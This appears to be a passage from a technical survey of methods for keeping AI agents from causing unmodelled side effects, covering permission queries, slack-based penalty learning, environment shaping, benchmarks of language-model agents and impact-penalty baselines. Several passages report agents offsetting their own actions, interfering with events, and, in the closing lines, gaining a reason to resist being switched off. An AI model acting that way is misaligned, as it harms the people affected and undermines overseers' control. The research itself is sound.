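In the office, permission to cross the carpet saves the agent 8 steps. If the user is right 90% of the time and the carpet is as likely to be free as locked, asking is worthwhile if a dirty carpet is less bad than 72 wasted steps. If the carpet has only a 10% chance of being free, the limit falls to 8 steps. If the agent could break a fragile heirloom instead, it should probably take the long way round without asking.

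A coding agent with its prompts switched off has the opposite default and acts unless something stops it. Even a user who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands makes such an agent safer. The user adds much less once a classifier is in place. If the two made their mistakes independently, having the user also review every command would reduce the share of dangerous commands missed from 11% to 9.5%. Each extra prompt would also make the user less attentive to later ones, which is a reason to ask few questions even when each seems useful.

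Crude feedback works best when the user can see a mistake while there is still time to correct it. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that took orders and served in a restaurant-style setting, where users could press a single button to make it reconsider. The robot completed 43 of 50 tasks, 8 of them only after button feedback. Users didn't have to understand the robot's features or predict the effects of a permission, but pressing the button after the robot had dropped a glass would have been too late.

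## Harms the agent's model does not record

The second of the six premises is that every harm is reflected in some feature of the agent's model. Suppose a car's model contains its position and speed but nothing about puddles or pedestrians. The car drives fast through a puddle and soaks someone at a bus stop. The model has no feature for whether a pedestrian is dry, so the user couldn't have locked it, the car couldn't have asked about it, and correct answers to the car's other questions wouldn't have helped.

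In this model, a street with a dry pedestrian and the same street with a soaked one are the same state, so the avoid set contains both or neither. A designer could include both by forbidding high speed everywhere. Suppose the road has 12 cells, 3 of them with puddles, and crossing a cell has an action cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. The ban raises the total cost of the trip from 12 to 24, while a car that could detect puddles would slow down only for those 3 cells, for a total of 15. The designer would also have to anticipate splashing.

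### Absent, unobserved and unrecognised features

A car may fail to protect pedestrians because it lacks one of three kinds of information, and Zhang and colleagues' method supplies only one of them.

| Gap | Example | What an agent of Zhang and colleagues' kind does |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is absent | The model has no feature for wet pedestrians | Splashes them and never asks |
| The feature is present but unobserved | A parked van hides the pedestrian from the car's camera | May take the street for empty |
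| The feature is present but unrecognised | The car can detect wet pedestrians, but nobody has told it that they mind | Treats the feature as unknown and keeps them dry unless the user permits otherwise |

The linear program can't account for the hidden pedestrian, because it assumes the agent always knows which state it is in. To be sure of splashing nobody, the car would have to slow down at every puddle where someone might be out of sight.

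Hidden features also make it harder for an agent to learn from feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out in their survey that the agent can link a complaint only to a range of possible states, so it may receive conflicting feedback about the same range. For example, the user may object on Monday when the car splashes someone behind the van, but say nothing about a splash on Tuesday when nobody is there, even though the car has the same information on both days.

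The agent doesn't always need to observe the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that if someone else reports it, observing the conditions that trigger it may be enough. For example, a car that registers puddles, nearby pedestrians and its own speed can learn from such reports when to slow down, even if it can't detect that it has splashed someone.

### Learning a penalty within a slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues built a method on this idea, first published in 2020 and described more fully in 2022. The agent begins with a model that is good enough for its task but contains no information about side effects. It collects feedback on its actions, trains a program to predict the penalty for actions it has no feedback on, and plans again using these predictions.

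The agent has two objectives in a fixed order. It puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as a slack δ allows, where δ is the largest loss on the task that the user will accept. Let V₁^π be the expected task reward of a policy π, V₁* the best possible task reward, and P^π the total penalty the agent expects. The agent then solves

minimise P^π subject to V₁^π ≥ V₁* − δ.

In their driving task, a splash has a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Suppose a pedestrian is standing next to one of the three puddles on the 12-cell road. With γ = 1, the slack has the following effect:

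| Slack | Where the car slows down | Cost of the trip | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nowhere | 12 | 20 |
| 1 | at the puddle with the pedestrian | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | there and at one other puddle | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | at all three puddles | 15 | 0 |

To find the smallest slack that avoids every side effect, the agent solves its task twice, once with all actions and once without those that have side effects. The slack is the difference in value between the two solutions, here 15 − 12 = 3. If the task has no solution without the actions that have side effects, the slack is infinite and the user has to choose a limit.

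A designer could instead multiply the penalty by a weight β and add it to the trip's time. The car would then slow down for the pedestrian if β is above 0.1 and for the other puddles if it is above 0.2. But the designer would have to decide how many minutes a clean rug or a dry coat is worth, whereas a slack is in the same unit as the task and limits how much worse the agent can do at it. The later method in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* nevertheless uses fixed weights. But an agent with a slack will use all of it even for a tiny benefit. If the third puddle were a damp patch with a penalty of 0.01, a car with a slack of 3 would still slow down for it.

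The 2022 article applies the slack to each action separately, which is much stricter than the table. In any state, the agent may choose only actions that lose at most (1 − γ)δ compared with the best one. With γ at 0.95, as in the experiments, and a slack of 3, the limit is 0.15. Slowing down for a puddle loses 1, so the car would never do it. If a task ends after finitely many steps, losses within this limit always add up to less than δ, so the agent can never use the full slack it needs to avoid every side effect. The agents in the experiments reduced their side effects considerably, so they probably followed a looser rule than the printed one.

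### What the agents learned

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 15 × 15 grids, using five layouts of the driving task and five of a task in which the agent pushes a box across a floor with surfaces it can damage. With 500 answers about randomly chosen actions, the agents reduced their penalties significantly, whether the user gave the exact penalty or only approved and rejected actions. Agents that tried out actions in a simulator without human feedback also learned to avoid side effects in a reasonable number of episodes. As the researchers increased the slack from 40% to 100% of the computed minimum, penalties tended to fall, while the agents completed the task about as efficiently.

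They also tried a weighted penalty for departing from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. With learned penalties, it did poorly no matter how much feedback the agent received, but with perfect knowledge of the penalties, it sometimes did about as well as an agent that knew every side effect beforehand. This suggests the weighted version is more sensitive to errors in what the agent has learned.

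When the box could not reach its goal without damaging some surface, the researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected cost of the task. Strict approval, where the user rejects every action with a side effect, worked less well in this case because the agent had to choose between mild and severe damage, and the user's answers don't distinguish the two.

In all of these tests, the agent's model included the features it needed for learning: floor type in one task, and puddles and nearby pedestrians in the other. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed these features, the agents became worse at avoiding side effects. The driving agent could use only its speed to predict the penalty. On the 12-cell road, it would receive complaints about driving fast in three cells and none in the other nine, but the program that learns the penalties would have no feature to distinguish the two groups. With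 a slack of 3, the agent would have no reason to slow down at the puddles rather than elsewhere. If it slowed down in three cells chosen at random, its average penalty would fall only from 20 to 15.

A side effect is "unmodeled" in the sense that the agent's model may lack the harm and its penalty, but the model must still contain features that indicate when the harm will occur. Position can sometimes substitute for a missing feature. For example, a car could learn to slow down at a puddle that is always in the same place, but this wouldn't work for pedestrians because they move.

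Saisubramanian and colleagues do not propose the method for safety-critical effects, because the agent puts its task first. In the example, a car with no slack drives past the pedestrian at full speed. The car would do the same if the puddle hid a hole that could throw the car onto the pavement. They write that for such effects the agent should put avoiding harm ahead of performing its task well, as Zhang and colleagues' prohibition requires.

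Unless the user can judge an action before the agent takes it, someone has to be harmed before the user can object. An agent that learns by trial and error can practise in a simulator, but designers build simulators as well as models, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey that simulators also leave out details of the real world.

### Rearranging the surroundings

If the agent's model is too limited for it to learn from feedback, the user may be able to change the environment instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. They mention Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. To prevent side effects, a user might cover a rug before an agent pushes a box over it. The agent doesn't need a feature for rugs, because the user already knows the rug needs protection.

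In their method, the agent plans its task and shows the user some sample routes. The user estimates the damage and considers a set of possible changes to the room. The best change ω is the one with the highest utility,

U(ω) = (penalty before the change − penalty after it) − cost of the change.

The agent then plans again in the changed room. If the agent can no longer finish its task within its slack, or if the damage has not decreased, the user undoes the change and tries another.

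Suppose a rug covers ten cells and the agent pushes the box over three of them, with a penalty of 5 for each. In the experiment, removing the rug costs 0.4 per cell, which gives a utility of 15 − 4 = 11. A protective sheet costs 0.2 per cell, which gives a utility of 15 − 2 = 13, so the user should choose the sheet. The user could also move the rug out of the agent's way, but the agent might later take another route and dirty it. A sheet that covers the whole rug protects it on every route.

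The experiment used simulated users. In the box-pushing task, they had 24 possible changes to choose from and found one that prevented all side effects after seeing at most five sample routes and testing at most six changes. An agent that learned from feedback failed to reduce the damage, but the comparison was biased towards shaping. The agent's model had no feature for the floor, and the agent had zero slack, so it couldn't have taken a longer route even if it had learned where the rug was.

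The other task involved a car and potholes, with a slack of 25%. The users could fill potholes or lower the speed limit. They prevented all side effects after seeing ten routes if they considered every possible change, but some side effects remained if they could evaluate only four changes.

Shaping can also prevent side effects that an agent can't avoid by itself, such as dirtying a rug that covers the whole floor. But the user must be able to predict the agent's behaviour and have the skill and authority to change the environment. A homeowner can cover a rug but probably can't drain a public road. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that a permanent change may interfere with the agent's later tasks or with other agents. The user still has to notice the harm, so neither shaping nor feedback helps a pedestrian if the user never sees the pedestrian getting wet.

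### Models with larger vocabularies

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise are more hopeful about models learned from data. When people write a planning model by hand, they usually write the goal at the same time and include only the effects that matter for it. A general-purpose learned model might have far more features, including ones for vases, puddles and pedestrians that the user never thought to mention. A planner could then identify side effects involving them before it acts, and either minimise the number of changes or ask a person which ones matter.

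They also see new dangers. Someone who didn't write the model may misunderstand its features, for instance by not knowing how small an object has to be to count as "small". The learned model may also wrongly show a side effect as impossible, and a user who relies on this may not include avoiding it in the goal. Including it might not help either, because a plan that avoids the side effect in the model could still cause it in reality.

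Whether a program that learns its own features would record such harms depends on how it chooses them. If it learns features from images, for example, and keeps only those that help it predict success at a task, it may leave out the wet pedestrian just as a human designer would. Klassen and colleagues therefore call for learning methods that capture more of an action's effects than the task requires. They propose this without testing it, and the experiments they cite used hand-written models that included the relevant features.

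A model with more features also has more that the agent can't avoid changing, such as battery level, and someone has to declare each of these free. The user may therefore have to answer many more questions before the model is useful.

They also discuss an approach that needs no additional features. In a method Nguyen and colleagues published in 2012, the planner offers the user several different plans to choose from. The user may know that one route passes a bus stop with a large puddle, and choose another, even if the car's model contains neither puddles nor bus stops. But people don't always have time to compare plans.

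### Can language models predict the harm?

A language model's training text probably mentions puddles, wet coats and annoyed pedestrians, so the model might supply information that a small planning model lacks. In *WebGuard* (2025), a language model first describes a web page, then predicts what an action on the page will do, and finally rates the risk as safe, low or high. The versions trained for this task give only the rating, because the training data contain no explanations. An agent could use such a rating to stop an action, but the rating would not identify which feature to lock or ask about.

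Predicting indirect effects is harder. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that changes a database as requested but silently removes a rule on which other services depend. It argues that agents built on language models mostly lack a way to foresee such consequences. *Software World Models* (2026) tries to provide one by training a language model on the results of code changes that were run. The model predicts which services a change will break and whether the project's own tests will detect it. Such training teaches the model about harms that somebody has measured, and some harms, such as annoying a pedestrian, are harder to measure than a broken service.

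Robots often can't see the danger. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models that process images as well as text on 161 simulated household tasks with 388 safety risks. In one task, the agent has to put an apple on a plate, but it can see that the plate is dirty only after opening a cabinet. The agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely, which Lu and colleagues attribute mainly to the agents failing to perceive or recognise risks. Telling the agents to list the risks before planning improved their safety by 9.3% on average, but reduced their success at the tasks by 9.4%.

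More sensors can help with unobserved features. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compares three vision-language models and finds that adding data on the robot's movement and its distance from objects can improve their predictions. However, the model that best judged whether the current situation was safe did not always give the earliest warning, and an agent needs the warning before it causes harm.

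Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested newer models on the same household benchmark. In one setting, the agent acted without a separate prediction. In another, a language model predicted what each action would do, and a guard sent the action back for revision if the predicted consequences were bad.

| Model | Tasks completed, without and with the guard | Tasks completed with confirmed safety, without and with the guard |
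|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.6%, 77.6% | 23.0%, 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 96.2%, 92.6% | 20.4%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.7%, 94.2% | 28.3%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 97.5%, 94.0% | 27.5%, 26.0% |

Without the guard, three of the four agents completed nearly all the tasks, but they were confirmed to have done so safely on far fewer. The safety figures are somewhat pessimistic because they treat runs with undetermined safety as unconfirmed. Excluding those runs raises the figures without the guard to between 23% and 34%. The guard clearly helped only Gemini.

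One reason is that the predictions missed many risks, especially several steps ahead. High accuracy can hide this. If 10 of 100 steps are risky and a predictor catches 3 of them with no false alarms, it is right 93% of the time but misses 70% of the risks.

Agents also made poor use of the predictions they had. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor when doing so was optional. In a separate test on office-type computer work, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B inverted predictions. Compared with normal predictions, these raised its safety score from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100 but lowered its task score from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a better safety score alone doesn't prove that the agent foresaw any harm.

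The predictor's job in these experiments is also easier than the car's. In the tests with the guard, the predictor received the safety rules and had to foresee when an action would break them. In the puddle example, nobody has written a rule about splashing. Zhao and colleagues came closer to this situation in one condition of a separate test of the predictions, where the models had only general advice about household safety.

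A language model might therefore be more useful to Zhang and colleagues' agent if it suggested features instead of judging actions. For example, it could suggest "pedestrian wet", which a designer could add to the car's model as an unknown feature. An unnecessary suggestion would make the agent ask an extra question or take a detour. But the designer would also have to model how speed and puddles lead to the pedestrian getting wet, because otherwise the linear program could not find a policy that prevents it.

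## Harms that depend on history, timing or combination

The third premise is that the user can judge each change by itself, regardless of what else has changed or when it happens. Suppose a home has an inner door between the living room and the hall, and an outer door between the hall and the street. The user doesn't mind the agent opening either door alone, but if both are open at once, the cat can get out. An agent of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe asks about each door separately. The user can honestly say yes twice, and the agent may then open both.

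### Two harmless changes

Let C_φ be the set of states in which feature φ has changed. If the user locks a set of features L, the avoid set is

Z = the union of C_φ over all φ in L.

The cat can escape only in states that belong to both C_inner and C_outer. This is an intersection, and no choice of L produces it:

| Locked doors | Forbidden positions | Harmless positions lost |
|---|---|---|
| neither | none, so the cat can escape | 0 |
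| inner | inner open, both open | 1 |
| outer | outer open, both open | 1 |
| both | inner open, outer open, both open | 2 |

The avoid set therefore either misses the harm or forbids something harmless. The user can still make the agent safe by locking at least one feature from every harmful combination, but this can also rule out many harmless states. Suppose a laboratory has ten doors, all shut at the start, and any two open doors let contaminated air through. The 11 harmless states are the one with every door shut and the ten with a single door open. To rule out every pair of open doors, the user has to lock nine doors, which leaves the agent only 2 of the 11 harmless states.

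Some changes are harmless only if another change comes first. *SafeMind* (2025), a set of safety tests for household agents built on language models, gives the example of an agent that should fill a pot before it turns on the stove, so that it doesn't heat an empty pot. If the user locks the stove, the agent can't cook, but if the user frees both the stove and the pot, the agent may turn on the stove too early.

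The linear program and the avoid conditions of Steinmetz and colleagues can both handle all of these cases. The linear program does so by setting the occupancy of the relevant states to zero. The difficulty is finding out which combinations the user minds. A designer could add a "both doors open" feature, which the agent computes from the two doors. This adds no states, and the agent would treat the feature as unknown until the user permitted it. But ten doors have 45 pairs, and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

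Choosing which questions to ask also becomes harder. In the office with four relevant features, the agent had to consider 16 patterns of permission. If the user may object to any combination of changes, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, because each of the 15 ways to change at least one of the four features can be acceptable or not.

### A door that must be shut by the end

Sometimes a change is acceptable only for a while. Zhang and colleagues call a feature revertible if the agent may change it during an episode (one run of the task) but must return it to its starting value by the end. Weld and Etzioni's restore conditions are similar, but the user's request takes priority over them, whereas revertibility is a hard constraint. Enforcing it requires adding a feature to the model that shows whether the episode is over. If a door starts closed and must be closed again at the end, the avoid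 set contains the states in which the episode is over and the door is open, but not those in which the agent is still working.

In the office example, the greedy method then asks whether door d2 is locked and whether it is revertible, while MMRQ-k asks whether d2 and the carpet are locked. These invented values reproduce those choices. The route through d2 is worth −4 if the agent leaves the door open and −5 if the agent shuts it, the route across the carpet is worth −6, and the long way round is worth −12.

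| Questions | Worst case | Value with the rival query | Value with this query | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is d2 locked? Is d2 revertible? | d2 locked, carpet free | −6 | −12 | 6 |
| Is d2 revertible? Is the carpet locked? | d2 free, carpet locked | −4 | −12 | 8 |
| Is d2 locked? Is the carpet locked? | d2 free | −4 | −5 | 1 |

An agent that knows only that door d2 isn't locked can open it and shut it again, which is acceptable whether d2 is free or revertible. In the middle row, the user answers that d2 isn't revertible. The door could then be either free or locked, so the agent has to leave it alone.

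When actions have uncertain results, whether a route is allowed can depend on how the episode ends. Suppose a push shuts the door nine times out of ten. If the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, there is always some chance that the door will still be open, so the linear program rules out opening it. If the episode ends only when the agent turns off the switch, the agent can keep pushing until the door shuts, so the linear program allows the route.

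Zhang and colleagues' shortcut is to always restore a feature, even if the user would sometimes let it stay changed. This is safe only if the change does no harm before the agent reverses it. An agent that treats the inner and outer doors as revertible will shut both before it finishes, but it may have both open at once before then. If the cat escapes during that time, shutting the doors won't undo the harm.

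### Harm that builds up over a whole run

In other cases, no single state is harmful. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) returns to the car that drives fast through puddles. A user may tolerate occasional splashes but not frequent ones. Suppose two cars reach the same place at the same speed, one after a single splash and the other after ten. If the model doesn't count splashes, both cars are in the same state, so an avoid set that forbids the second car's state also forbids the first's. Researchers call such side effects non-Markovian because they depend on more than the present state and action.

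Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, define side effects for whole trajectories. They divide all complete trajectories into categories, such as no side effect, mild and severe, so that each trajectory τ belongs to exactly one. Let Cᵢ(τ) be 1 if τ belongs to the harmful category i and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Cᵢ(τ) ] ≤ dᵢ for every i,

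where dᵢ is the largest share of runs with that side effect that the user will tolerate. Usually nobody can write down Cᵢ, so Low and colleagues train a classifier to estimate it. The classifier is a recurrent neural network, which reads a trajectory one step at a time and updates a summary of what it has read. It learns from labelled trajectories, which the researchers collected from an agent that was learning the task without regard to side effects.

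The classifier guides the agent through a penalty. For each category, a weight λᵢ rises while the estimated share of bad runs is above dᵢ and falls when it is below. The agent maximises

expected reward − Σᵢ λᵢ ( E[ Ĉᵢ(τ) ] − dᵢ ),

where Ĉᵢ is the classifier's estimate. It also has to work out which of its actions to change. The simpler of two methods uses only the classifier's verdict. After a bad run, it makes every action in that run less likely, including the harmless ones. The better method uses the planning model to calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the trajectory and, through it, the classifier's output. It can therefore correct the few steps that caused the problem. In a test where an agent pushed a box over delicate surfaces, the average penalty was 59 with the simpler method and 0.3 with the better one. (The side effects in that test depended on single actions.)

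Low and colleagues then tried two tasks in which side effects depended on history, and aimed to avoid them in 95% of runs. In the first, an agent crosses a plane with a dirty zone between it and its goal. One step in the zone is harmless, two or three steps are a mild side effect, and four or more are a severe one. In the second, an agent heats several rooms, one of which turns out to contain servers. The reward favours about 21.75°C, but the server room shouldn't stay above 21°C for more than one step in a row. They trained the classifier for each task on nearly 200,000 labelled trajectories, and it was right about 99% of the time.

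An agent that ignored side effects caused them in nearly every run of both tasks. The better method almost always met the target in the first task and met it in most training runs in the second. The simpler method never met the target in the first task and failed to settle on an acceptable policy in the second.

An ordinary avoid set might have done nearly as well in the first task. In the training run that Low and colleagues describe in detail, the agent learned to go around the dirty zone and didn't use the one step it was allowed there. Forbidding the whole zone also prevents the agent from spending two steps in it, just as locking one door prevents two from being open. The classifier would help more if the only good route crossed the zone in a single step.

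To use such an allowance fully, an agent has to keep track of how much of it remains. The policies of Low and colleagues depend only on the present state. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, also give the policy the classifier's summary of the history. In one of their tasks, a simulated car earns reward for driving in a circle but may be outside a safe zone for at most three of the last 20 steps. When the car is outside, its position alone doesn't determine whether another step there is allowed. Their agent reached its target of 90% safe runs on the walking and driving tasks. A version without the summary did worse in the circle task and two others, although it did reasonably well in most of the rest.

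Low and Kumar's definition is narrower than the 2023 definition because it counts a trajectory as safe only if every part of it is safe. This excludes revertible features, which the agent may change if it later restores them. For example, if it is unsafe for the agent to open a door and leave it open, then it is also unsafe to open the door and later shut it, because that run starts with the same unsafe steps.

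### Agents that are harmless alone

Harmful combinations can also involve several agents. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, describe robots that push boxes in neighbouring areas. The noise is disturbing only when two neighbours push at the same time on certain surfaces. If each robot's model contains only its own position and box, its avoid set can't depend on whether a neighbour is pushing, so it must either always forbid pushing on those surfaces or always allow it.

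A single planner could control all the robots, because the harm would then be an ordinary combination of features in its model. But if each robot has 60 possible positions, two robots have 3,600 joint positions and six have about 47 billion. Choudhury and colleagues instead let each robot learn its own task separately. Each robot then discards actions that would worsen its performance on that task by more than a set amount, called the slack. It chooses among the remaining actions together with its neighbours, using a shared estimate of the joint penalty.

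With six robots, this removed about 60% of the side effects in simulation, compared with about 50% when the robots learned without coordinating. With seven robots in larger areas, it removed 90%, but the robots used 36% of their permitted loss on average, compared with under 3% for six. Some noise remained because the method puts the robots' tasks first and doesn't forbid them from making noise together.

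People also have to work out which robot should change its behaviour. Saisubramanian and colleagues pointed out in their survey that this is hard when feedback concerns joint actions. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide the joint penalty according to how much each robot could have reduced it. If R is the present penalty, R* the largest possible penalty and Rᵢ the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls, then robot i's share is proportional to

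R* + R − Rᵢ,

leaving out a tiny constant. Suppose two robots block a corridor with large shelves, for a penalty of 10, which is also the maximum. The first could have carried a small shelf and avoided the penalty, while the second had no better option. Their scores are 20 and 10, so the first robot receives a penalty of 6.7 and the second 3.3, even though the second could have done nothing about it.

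In a test with two real robots, this method reduced the share of states with side effects from 40% to 10%. The layout made some side effects unavoidable. The robots received a penalty when one or both were in a marked area, so a robot could cause side effects by itself. The simulations have a similar problem. Their penalty grows with log(αN + 1), where N is the number of robots involved and α is positive, so a lone robot always incurs at least half the penalty of two. Choudhury and colleagues' experiment is a better test of agents that are harmless alone.

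### Writing the history into the state

A defender of avoid sets can reply that these harms only seem to depend on history because the state leaves out something important. If the car's state includes the number of splashes so far, a designer can add a feature for "more than two splashes" and lock it. The counter has to stay free, because locking it would forbid even the first splash. In general, the designer replaces each state s with a pair (s, m), where m is a memory that the agent updates at every step. The agent can then use the same linear program, and if the avoid set contains every harmful pair, the argument that staying out of forbidden states ensures safety holds again.

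Some rules about order don't need a memory of past actions. *SafeMind* treats the requirement that one action come before another as a separate kind of constraint, and gives the example of releasing the pressure in a pressure cooker before opening it. If the model includes the pressure, the designer can instead forbid opening the cooker while the pressure is high. That also covers a second meal, whereas a rule that release must come before opening leaves unclear whether one release is enough for both meals. A time limit, such as turning off the stove within two steps, needs only a small counter.

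Srivastava and colleagues learn the memory from examples. They use a finite state controller, a small network of nodes in which the agent's present node summarises what has happened so far. If σ is a label for the latest step, such as "fast, puddle, no pedestrian", and δ(u′ | u, σ) is the probability of moving from node u to node u′, then

P(u′, s′ | u, s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · δ(u′ | u, σ).

The agent plans over pairs of controller nodes and states, using a linear program that limits side effects and the loss of task reward. In one task, driving fast through puddles away from pedestrians counts as a side effect only if it makes up more than 25% of the route. A seven-node controller trained on 300 trajectories classified 89% of new trajectories correctly, and the agent using it caused no side effects in 10,000 simulated runs. An earlier method without memory caused side effects in at least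 94% of runs, but it did just as badly when side effects depended on single actions, because it divides its slack into very small portions. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the memory helped.

Seven nodes multiply the number of states by at most seven, but other kinds of memory can multiply it by much more. Suppose a house has ten doors, all shut at the start, and the agent must remember which ones it has ever opened. This takes ten yes-or-no features, which multiply the number of states by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the model already shows which doors are open now, the number of possible states grows by a factor of only about 58, because each door goes from two possible conditions (open or shut) to three (open, shut after being opened, or never opened). If the order in which the agent first opened the doors also matters, there are 9,864,101 possible histories.

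A designer can often merge histories. For the car that may spend at most three of the last 20 steps outside the safe zone, there are over a million patterns of steps inside and outside. Only 1,351 of them obey the rule, and the designer can treat all the others as one. But the designer must know the rule to do this, and one of Low and colleagues' objections to larger states is that nobody knows all the side effects beforehand. They also object that larger states make planning harder.

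For agents that use software tools, people sometimes do know the rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that opens sensitive data before checking who the user is. One yes-or-no feature, "identity checked", is enough to prevent this. Its system checks each tool call against such rules as the language model generates it, and the paper reports no violations in its tests. *MENTOR* (2026) turns rules about the order of tool calls into a graph and marks which calls are unsafe at each point. It can also require certain actions before the agent finishes, much like shutting a revertible door. A language model interprets the task and some of the tools' outputs, so a misreading could put the agent at the wrong point in the graph.

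Learning the memory from examples still requires human knowledge. Srivastava and colleagues assume that someone supplies the labels for puddles, pedestrians and speed, and if the model has no feature for puddles, it can't count them. Low and colleagues' classifier doesn't need these labels, but someone still has to recognise which trajectories are harmful. The classifier also summarises the history as a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so the agent couldn't sensibly ask a user whether it may change one of them.

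## Worlds that change by themselves, and harm by inaction

The fourth premise is that every feature starts with a harmless value and keeps it unless the agent changes it. Suppose the user has locked the carpet in the office, and at every step there is a 1% chance that a colleague walks across it in muddy shoes. The agent needs 12 steps to reach the switch by the long route, which gives the carpet an 11% chance of getting dirty in that time. A dirty carpet puts the agent in the avoid set, no matter who dirtied it. No policy can rule that out, so the linear program has no solution.

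Suppose the colleague can come in only through door d1, and the agent is allowed to shut it and has time to do so. Every permitted policy then shuts her out, so the agent shuts the door. The user probably meant only that the agent shouldn't dirty the carpet, not that it should keep colleagues away from it. Freeing the carpet doesn't help, because the agent may then walk across it too.

A designer could replace the carpet feature with "the agent has dirtied the carpet" and lock only that. This is easy to record in the model when the agent leaves the footprints. It is harder when the agent leaves a door open and the wind blows leaves in, because the designer then has to decide whether the agent or the wind dirtied the carpet.

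The premise also fails if something is already wrong at the start. Suppose a pan is on fire in the flat when the agent arrives to clean the kitchen floor. If the pan is locked or unknown, the agent may leave it burning, since that changes nothing, but may not put the fire out, since that would lead into the avoid set. If the model predicts no further damage, the agent won't ask about the pan, because changing it wouldn't help clean the floor. If the model predicts that the curtains will catch fire, and they are unknown too, the agent has no permitted policy until it asks about the pan or the curtains. Weld and Etzioni's one-sided conditions do slightly better. A condition that protects "the pan is not burning" is false at the start, so it lets the agent put the fire out but doesn't require it to.

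Whitelisting also takes account of direction. The designer lists acceptable kinds of change, such as "burning to extinguished" or "dirty to clean", and the agent incurs a penalty for any other change. The list can allow the agent to put out a fire but not to start one. The main objection is that whitelisting leads to interference, in which the agent prevents changes that it did not cause and that nobody wanted stopped. If "served to eaten" is not on the list, the agent has a reason to take a person's lunch away before they can eat it. If the designer adds it, the agent can destroy the lunch without penalty. The agent could ignore changes that would have happened without it, but then it needs a way to identify them.

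### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices that every penalty for side effects involves. One is the baseline, the state with which the agent compares the present state. The other is a measure d of how far apart the two are. If s′ is the baseline state, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

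at each step, where β is the weight of the penalty. An avoid set uses the starting state as its baseline, with a prohibition in place of the penalty. The alternatives are the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing at the last step only.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in two small grid worlds with a conveyor belt. In the first, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Taking the dish off counts as interference. In the second, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The agent may then put the vase back and let it break. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own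 earlier actions.

| Baseline | Sushi to leave alone | Vase to rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish, because it was uneaten at the start | keeps the vase safe |
| Inaction from the start | leaves the dish | puts the vase back, because it would have broken |
| Inaction from the previous step | leaves the dish | keeps the vase safe |

Suppose the agent rescues the vase at step 2 of a 20-step episode, and every later step with a whole vase brings a penalty of 1 under the second baseline. If the agent keeps the vase, it ends with 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back at once and the vase breaks at step 6, it ends with 47. Under the third baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue only at the step when it happens, and gains nothing by reversing it.

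The table gives the usual results, but a few measures of distance behaved differently. A penalty for being unable to return to the starting state didn't lead to interference with the sushi, because the agent couldn't return whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's choices. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the weight β for each penalty using a measure of performance hidden from the agent. A real designer wouldn't have this measure, so the successes may overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. The failures are stronger evidence, because they occurred at all eight weights tried.

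The third baseline has trouble with delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The agent therefore has to predict what would happen if it took its latest action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it had skipped that action too.

Even this isn't always enough. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so walking away adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to shut the door. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the vase stays whole in the baseline,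 so the agent shuts the door to avoid a penalty for breaking it. The linear program would also have the agent shut the door if the vase's condition were a locked feature and the model included the wind.

Shutting the door is also offsetting, but here the user wants it. The paper distinguishes the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. Saving the vase was the purpose of taking it off the belt, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. The paper proposes using as the baseline what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is safe, so that it loses reward if it puts the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that many tasks have no single state that marks success. They add that the agent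 may pursue the rewarded states despite their side effects, and that it gains a reason to resist being switched off because it keeps receiving reward after the task is done.

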